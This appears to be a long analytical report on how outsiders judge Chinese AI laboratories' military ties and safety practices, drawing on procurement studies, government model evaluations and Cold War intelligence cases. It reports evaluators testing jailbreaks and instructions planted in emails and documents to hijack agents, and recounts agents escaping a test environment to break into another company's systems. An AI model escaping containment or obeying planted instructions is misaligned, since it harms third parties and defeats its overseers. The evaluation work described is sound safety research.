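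The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and writing by researchers at a state academy about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Any of the three motives would lead companies to offer free downloads today. If Chinese companies raised their prices sharply after foreign firms came to rely on them, that would support the chairmen's view, though a startup with investors to satisfy might do the same.

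### How analysts infer military use

An army that wants to buy AI from commercial companies has to tell them what it needs, so China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes requests for proposals and contract award notices. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* found the requests strikingly explicit and suggested that the PLA was trying to reach suppliers it doesn't usually deal with. The PLA asked for gait recognition, software that recovers deleted data, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also lists autonomous combat vehicles, ship tracking and systems for finding targets.

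McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) conducted the largest public study of the award notices, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners, and they looked up the websites and business registrations of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

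Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The old defense industry still got most of the money. Contracts averaged about $747,000 for state-owned companies and $170,000 for the newcomers. China Electronics Technology Group, a maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

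The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI widely, but weak evidence of how much AI it has. It lacks classified purchases and a set of contracts from early 2023. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, less than half the value of Tencent's deal to rent Nvidia chips in Japan. Some titles don't identify the product. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the military, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". An outsider can learn the seller and the price from that notice, but very little about the purpose.

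Ownership is also hard to establish. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, and they expect that many of the 243 have indirect or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts in this group, used to be a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The parent reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

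A contract shows that somebody in the army wanted a product and agreed to pay for it. The supplier still has to deliver something that works, a unit has to adopt it, and commanders have to trust it in an operation. If two-thirds of projects passed each step, about 30 percent would pass all three. The true rates are unknown, and public notices do not cover any of these steps.

Patents and papers can provide some evidence of intended use. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms. It also won five contracts in the study, including one for AI that distinguishes unusual magnetic signals. A patent alone shows only that somebody worked out a method, but the contracts show that the army was paying the same institute for related work.

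Military researchers also publish papers about their experiments. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to collect and process intelligence. This use doesn't show that Meta intended to equip the Chinese army, but analysts can easily make the mistake of inferring that intent for a Chinese company when the PLA requests its model by name.

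Company ties are the weakest of these clues. Seyfferth (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, wrote that four founders of Zhipu had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence. This past funding doesn't show whether Zhipu now intends to serve the intelligence services. Judging that would require knowing what the company has supplied them since.

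### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The House chairmen's report makes a more direct claim about Zhipu, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgment that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration for high confidence. The chairmen's report does not describe what the visitors discussed.

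Readers can't check how the committees know about the visits. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen drew on hearings, agency advisories and classified briefings. The public annex on Zhipu takes up less than a page of the version on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, which also lists a classified annex. The chairmen want Congress to restrict Chinese models and support American ones, so they had a reason to publish the most worrying interpretation. Their account of the visits may still be true, and the classified annex may contain better evidence.

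The bureau did not need to visit Zhipu's offices to get Zhipu's published models, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on an isolated network. If the visits were about the company's products, they were more likely about something a download doesn't provide, such as help with customization or access to an unreleased model. But the officers might also have come to inspect the company's security or warn it about foreign spies. An American analyst would want to know whether officers from other bureaus visited other laboratories just as often, because if they did, the visits would be weak evidence about Zhipu in particular.

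The purchasing records in the House report are easier to assess. In October 2024 the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network. In January 2026 it asked for servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run Qwen and DeepSeek. On 2 July it requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where soldiers practice attacks and defense, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

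These requests show that parts of the PLA want commercial language models for paperwork and cyberattack training. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. The requests also do not show what DeepSeek's managers want, since an integrator or a PLA unit could install open weights without asking the developer, paying it or signing an agreement. Airbnb, for example, runs customized Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States, and told the House investigators that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

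Criminals can also use a model with public weights, so the developer's intentions matter mainly before release. Hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public accounts cited in the House report, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### Unreleased models

Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it for weeks. They can also query a model behind an API, though its owner may block them or change the model without notice. They can't test a model that stays in the laboratory, and it has no customers who might complain about it. The only evidence is indirect, such as a job advertisement, a published method that seems to need a larger model than any the company has released, or a remark by an employee.

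If officials discussed access to unreleased models in the July talks, they presumably thought that companies had strong ones or would have them soon. The October rules will widen the gap between what Beijing knows and what foreigners know. Companies must register before they export a listed technology, and MiniMax's registration already includes models it has not published, so the ministry may know about some models before their release. A model that a company built only for the armed forces might never appear on either side's public record.

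Chinese analysts have the same problem with American laboratories. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from accessing Mythos or Fable, its counterpart for general use. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organizations. A Chinese analyst could read Anthropic's public descriptions of Mythos but could not test it or know whether an American intelligence agency was using it.

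Pentagon contracts are as ambiguous as the PLA's. In 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together the four ceilings exceed the value of every priced contract in CSET's study, but they don't show how much the Pentagon spent or which units use the models.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, had to reason from capability alone in a September 2026 article. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China, as Martin (2026) observed in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. In July, two of Reuters' sources had said officials feared that Washington might turn Mythos on Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has responded to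 such fears by saying that China needs a Mythos of its own.

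## Safety practice inside foreign laboratories

Whatever a laboratory plans to do with its models, outsiders also want to know about its *safety practice*, meaning how it tests, secures and restrains them. Testing includes looking for dangerous abilities before release. Securing a model means protecting its weights from theft and keeping the model inside the systems where it belongs. Restraint includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and monitoring what it does.

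A company's publications may not reflect its safety practice, because it can publish a framework and ignore it, or test carefully and publish nothing. Chinese documents are also harder to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Asia Society's collection of reports from the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo wrote that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to AI escaping human control. A Chinese company's report that its model passed an *anquan* assessment may mean mainly that the model avoids forbidden political topics.

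American evaluators also measure the same property. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, scored models by how many Communist Party talking points their answers agreed with. CAISI (2025) labeled a high score censorship, though a Chinese regulator might consider it compliance.

Evidence about safety practice comes from published frameworks, tests of released models, conversations with staff and access inside the company. Each source gives an outsider a closer view of the laboratory's daily work than the one before.

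### Published commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to use red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. The number of government standards is also growing. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organizations met in Shanghai in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

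Research on AI safety and political attention to it have also grown. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows AI safety in China, found in a 2025 survey that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that year's Shanghai conference, cited an opening speech by Premier Li Qiang as a sign of high-level support. In 2026 Xi gave the conference's keynote for the first time, and AI safety was one of the speech's two main themes.

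An analyst can learn from all this what companies have promised and what regulators are likely to ask for, but not whether engineers run the tests. Zhou Bowen, who directs the government-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued in the official magazine of China's internet regulator that companies build models first and add guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). His laboratory specializes in testing models, so he benefits if others take testing more seriously. Still, his complaint is more credible than the same one from an American rival, because he was criticizing his own country's industry in a government magazine.

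When Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Zhipu wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected". It also limited the most sensitive features to security partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

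The delay is evidence that Zhipu's managers thought about misuse before release. It's weaker evidence of how carefully they dealt with it, because two weeks is a short time and a company can advertise a model by calling it dangerous. Zhipu's list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it identified in 269 open-source projects is easier to check, since the projects' maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real.

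### Testing the released model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded Zhipu's model and ran it on its own servers, so Zhipu could neither watch the tests nor change the model partway through. CAISI first reproduced two of the company's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

It judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Capability matters here because a weak model needs less restraint.

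The tests of refusals bear more directly on safety practice. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even after CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, where the purpose was less plainly stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Zhipu had evidently trained the model to refuse some requests, but the training worked better on openly malicious requests than on dangerous tasks that were not worded that way.

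CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack the model while it worked as an agent, by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. Zhipu had published no results on hijacking, hacking or refusals, so an analyst who had only its documents would have underestimated the model. The test can't show whether the resistance came from deliberate safety work or from greater capability.

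American companies often add separate filters to their models to block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI left those filters on when it tested the American models' refusals, but tested GLM-5.2 without any because people who download it get none. That is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could do with each product, but it doesn't show what protections Zhipu provides on its own online service, which CAISI didn't test. CAISI also called its results a lower bound on misuse, since people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

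Moonshot's Kimi K3 was harder to test. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined it in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights, and Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent for progress toward working attacks, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

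The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable models. K3 may be better than this small sample suggests, since a model with a 30 percent success rate would have about a 15 percent chance of finishing no more than once in ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and real ones usually do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

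Other testers have reached different conclusions about the size of the gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Their results and CAISI's may both be right, since CAISI's hardest test measured how far a model could turn a known flaw into an attack, with the American models' outer filters switched off. UK AISI agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

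CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips, so a Chinese reader might distrust its rankings. But that reader can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests.

### What the weights leave out

A trained model's weights contain almost no information about how the model was trained. Suppose two laboratories produced identical weights. One trained the model on an isolated network, tested each version before staff could use it and logged everyone who accessed the weights. The other left the system connected to the internet and gave every employee a copy. Testing the two models would give the same scores.

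A model may also be dangerous before it is released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No test of a finished product would have revealed this failure of containment. Outsiders learned about it because Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If an agent at a Chinese laboratory had escaped and damaged only the laboratory's own computers, foreigners might never have heard about it.

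Triolo similarly says evaluators need access to the training infrastructure, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and records of the model's internal activity. A tester can download a model and study its final internal activity, but earlier checkpoints and the infrastructure stay in the laboratory. Testers can sometimes use a model's answers to guess how it was trained, as Graphistry's researchers did when they suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models. Zhipu didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

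### Two accounts of one conference

Some people who work in a laboratory will talk about what happened during training, but their accounts are hard to check, and visitors hear different things depending on whom they meet. Triolo and Graylin, both fellows of Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, came back from the July conference with very different impressions.

Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a duty to comply with government rules, which they already find burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he thought even the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons got little attention. Several people argued that American chip controls worsen the problem because a laboratory short of compute is more likely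 to cut corners on testing, which may be true, though these people also want the chips.

Triolo described a network of evaluators that was maturing quickly. Zhou's Shanghai laboratory trains large models itself, which gives its staff the engineering skills to test other people's. It runs OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of tests for language models and models that handle images. It also has an AI safety research program that includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In Beijing, an institute at Tsinghua University works on international standards for evaluation, and a group led by Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks, including risks to human survival. Triolo considered Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking.

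Graylin and Triolo were mostly describing different institutions. Graylin was writing about companies and their regulators, and Triolo about research institutes, and each conceded much of the other's point. Graylin noted that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved one. Zhou's complaint about guardrails fits this reading, because Zhou headed the institution that most impressed Triolo and had criticized companies in much the same terms as Graylin.

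Other evidence supports Triolo on the quality of the evaluators. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results of the Shanghai laboratory's tests for extreme risks similar to his own company's. Singer adds that such tests are still largely unstandardized in both countries, so similar results don't establish that either set of tests is adequate.

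The institutions' influence is less certain. China's counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of organizations that started in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it gives prominent roles to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Ministers listen to these people, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that the association faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence. In July 2026 the association organized a closed-door session on evaluation and standards at the Shanghai conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). A foreign analyst can establish that the meeting took place, but not whether any company changed its testing afterward.

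Graylin and Triolo disagree about where the government is heading. Graylin thought regulators were still focused on content and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far. Triolo thought the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 a month later doesn't settle the matter. Zhipu was worried about hackers misusing the model, which fits Graylin's view that Chinese officials and companies will take misuse more seriously than loss of control. Triolo's view would have more support if a regulator delayed a model because one of the institutes found that it resisted human control.

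### Inside the laboratory

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews based on access inside American laboratories. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, the company gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. No outside evaluator has published a comparable review of a Chinese laboratory.

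A review in October 2026 shows how much even modest access can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. They had access only to the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

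The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader of the public report could have reached the same verdict for the wrong reason, and the reason matters because the next models will be more capable.

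The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private one had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

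METR had much deeper access for that work. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see.

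Some failures become public only because the company reports them. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Testing Anthropic's ordinary public service would not have revealed the gap.

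In both comparisons of Anthropic's private and public reports, the private version was more worrying. Two examples from one company can't establish how often that happens or show that Chinese monitoring is worse, but they do show that a reassuring public document is weak evidence. Foreign analysts of Chinese laboratories face a larger version of this problem, since Anthropic, an American company, publishes unusually detailed reports.

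Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a Chinese laboratory monitors its models well, and the laboratory then publishes a reassuring safety report. If a laboratory with good monitoring would do that 90 percent of the time and one with poor monitoring 70 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and the estimate rises to only 56 percent. If the laboratory publishes nothing, the estimate falls to 25 percent. That would be too harsh for a company that keeps quiet for commercial reasons, and Zhipu's unreported resistance to hijacking is a reason not to read too much into silence.

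A Chinese analyst studying Anthropic is somewhat better placed, because METR publishes its reviews and states what the company redacted. The analyst must still decide whether to trust an American nonprofit that worked under Anthropic's redaction rules. Americans would have the same doubts about a review of DeepSeek by the Shanghai laboratory, which has government support and builds its own models. But they would learn a good deal from a review that described the reviewers' access and disclosed what DeepSeek had removed.

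## Contact with people: dialogue, visits, defectors and costly signals

Engineers know whether their laboratory tests its models properly, and ministers know what they have asked the laboratory to build. Foreigners can try to find out by talking to them, visiting, or waiting for one of them to defect. Political scientists disagree about how much one great power can learn about another's plans in these ways.

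### Whether intentions can be known

Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argued that great powers can never be confident that a rival's intentions are peaceful. Only a handful of people know a state's real plans for using force, and they want to keep those plans secret. A rival therefore has to infer the plans from what it can see, and Rosato thinks every visible clue is unreliable. A country that wants only security might still attack first to get it. Shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace either. Rosato counts the Germany of 1914 as a liberal power, and it fought four other liberal powers. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. Deep cuts in a state's own forces would be more convincing, but great powers rarely make them because the cuts would leave them exposed.

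An answer would also go out of date, since leaders get replaced or change their minds. Rosato concluded that if China kept rising, "great power conflict is destiny". In a 2021 book, he examined pairs of states that had supposedly trusted each other, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War, and found that they too had been suspicious and had struggled for advantage.

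In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), four scholars who had already published reasons for more optimism replied to the longer article behind Rosato's argument. Andrew Kydd's 2005 book on trust used the same Soviet case. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so giving them up was good evidence that he had no such plan. Rosato is right that such cuts are rare, but their rarity also makes them informative.

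Charles Glaser answered that rivals may not need to know each other's intentions so precisely. In a 2011 essay he argued that nuclear weapons and the Pacific Ocean make it very hard for China or the United States to conquer the other, so each can tolerate some doubt. That argument may not apply to AI, because an ocean does not protect against a cyberattack. Mark Haas and John Owen had both written books arguing that leaders with similar political beliefs trust each other more easily, an advantage that American and Chinese leaders largely lack.

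Rosato makes a strong case against certainty about intentions, but analysts who give warning only need to notice in time that a dangerous explanation has become more likely. His point about the future is harder to answer, because even a sincere promise from Xi in 2026 would be weak evidence of what China will do in 2030.

### Personal impressions and military inventories

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined how three governments judged a rival's intentions: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration during the collapse of détente with the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration at the end of the Cold War. She found that leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid personal experience, above all face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies relied on the rival's military inventory, which they were good at counting.

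Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Ronald Reagan also trusted his impressions. By the summer of 1988 he had met Gorbachev four times, and he told a reporter in Moscow that he had been talking about another era when he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. American intelligence agencies still saw a huge Soviet arsenal and were slower to recognize the change. Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about the same Soviet behavior, which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw as a plan to expand and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw as opportunism. Carter changed his mind sharply after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

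A leader's confidence after a meeting is a poor guide to whether they understood the other side, since Reagan's impressions were right but Chamberlain's were disastrous. According to Yarhi-Milo, leaders sometimes ignore costly signals in favor of information that is easy to produce but more vivid. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she argued that they often set aside their own experts' evaluations too.

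The same split could easily appear in AI. Chip counts are the new inventory, and the agencies that produce them have reason to think they matter, while leaders form impressions in person, often over dinner. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump told Fox News that Xi had been "very surprised at how well we have done with AI". Xi may have been surprised, or he may have been being polite and seen an advantage in letting Trump think so.

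### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is weak evidence of intentions when a liar could make it as easily as an honest person. In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments make themselves believed. A government *ties its hands* when it does something that will hurt it later if it backs down, such as promising on television to defend an ally. It *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it won't get back whatever happens next, such as by mobilizing an army. A government that cared little about the ally wouldn't think the mobilization worth the money. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this makes war more likely because two governments that have both promised not to retreat may be unable to back down.

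Tying hands seems to suit democracies, where voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials can punish leaders this way in many one-party states. Jessica Chen Weiss found that Beijing sometimes ties its hands by allowing protests. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it let crowds gather, which made concessions riskier. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, it kept protesters off the streets and settled the dispute.

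In 2023 CSET applied these ideas to AI and added two more types of signal.

| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Models whose workings are easier to interpret |

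CSET also discussed Anthropic, which had built a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but chose not to release its own first. By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up a great deal of money and attention that a company interested only in winning the market would have wanted. CSET cautioned that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that officials who don't know the technology well enough can misread a signal.

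A signal separates honest parties from liars when

cost to an honest party < gain from being believed < cost to a liar

Suppose a laboratory would earn an extra $500 million if foreign customers believed it was careful. Publishing a safety pledge would cost it perhaps $1 million in lawyers and staff time, whether or not it meant to keep the pledge. Careful and careless laboratories will therefore both publish one, which is the problem with the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and with similar American ones. A pledge becomes a costly signal only if someone can catch the company breaking it and penalize it.

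Opening a laboratory to foreign evaluators is good evidence that it is careful only if the evaluators are likely enough to discover carelessness. Suppose, for illustration, that opening is worth $500 million to any laboratory and costs $50 million in staff time and leaked know-how, and that a careless laboratory loses another $1 billion if the evaluators discover its carelessness. If the chance of discovery is 80 percent, opening would cost a careless laboratory $850 million on average, so it stays closed while a careful one opens. If the chance is 30 percent, the careless laboratory's expected cost falls to $350 million, so it opens too. Under these assumptions, a visit stops distinguishing the two once the chance of discovery drops below 45 percent. An invitation is therefore weak evidence when the host chooses which rooms the evaluators see, because that makes carelessness easier to hide.

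Refusing a visit is weaker evidence of a laboratory's intentions than accepting one. A careful Chinese laboratory might turn away American evaluators for fear of prosecution for leaking secrets, and a careful American laboratory would be unlikely to welcome evaluators from a Chinese state institute.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so for most of the next two decades other governments had to rely on what they could see from outside.

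American satellites photographed suspicious Soviet sites in the 1970s, some with tall chimneys and refrigerated bunkers. But vaccine factories also need cold storage, and the fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons are indoors. Much of the weapons program belonged to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American agencies suspected a leak, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. From 1987 the Soviet Union submitted yearly declarations about its high-security laboratories under the treaty, naming several military sites but admitting no weapons work.

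In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to Paris. He told British interviewers that Biopreparat's real purpose was to make weapons, and that Soviet scientists had engineered plague bacteria to resist antibiotics. The program he described was many times larger than Western agencies had thought.

The American and British governments raised this privately with Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and filled the schedule with long meals and speeches. The visitors still found a chamber that appeared to be built for testing explosive germ weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which the institute had no permission to hold.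 Managers then denied this. The experts went home convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, but the Soviet government admitted nothing.

Soviet officials, including Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov and the deputy head of Biopreparat, made a return visit in December 1991. Alibek had believed that the United States was lying when it said it had given up germ weapons in 1969. He saw derelict buildings at the old American production site in Arkansas and decided that the Americans had really stopped. According to Alibek, his superiors wanted the report to state the opposite. He left for the United States with his family in 1992 and told American officials about the rest of the program, including a factory in Kazakhstan that could make about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war.

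The inspections achieved less than the two defectors did. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to end, and that September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit nonmilitary sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Western inspectors never entered the main military laboratories. Other scientists have doubted some of Alibek's later claims, such as that Soviet researchers had combined smallpox with other viruses.

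Human sources were also slow. Alibek estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the program at its peak, but no senior member told the West about it until 17 years after the treaty. Most saw only a small part of the program, few could travel, and informing was extremely dangerous. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred engineers, so we can't assume that it would leak within a year or two.

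### Curveball

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories where Iraq made germ weapons. The Germans sent about 100 reports of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and he became known by his code name, Curveball. American intelligence agencies relied mainly on his story when they judged in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile germ factories. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the trucks to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks later and found no such laboratories.

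Both Pasechnik and Curveball described hidden biological programs, but British experts could question Pasechnik for months, and inspectors could then visit the places he described. No CIA officer interviewed Curveball until March 2004. Several years before the events he claimed to know about, he had left the site where he said the trucks loaded. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks would have taken, but some analysts supposed that the Iraqis had put it up to deceive satellites, and so treated evidence against the story as a sign of Iraqi deception. A German officer warned the CIA in 2002 that Curveball might be making it up, and in 2011 Curveball told The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

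The 100 reports were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because they all came from one man who wanted to stay in Germany. An analyst who treated them as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, would multiply the odds of a secret program by nearly 14,000. An engineer who leaves a Chinese laboratory with a story about a military project may be telling the truth, as Pasechnik was, but Washington would have to ask what the engineer hopes to get in return and whether anyone can check a detail that only a real participant would know. Beijing would have to ask the same questions about a disgruntled OpenAI employee.

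### The US-China AI channel

Official talks let governments question each other directly. At the first US-China government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, the choice of delegates was also informative. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese side, and infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady US-China relations as a whole.

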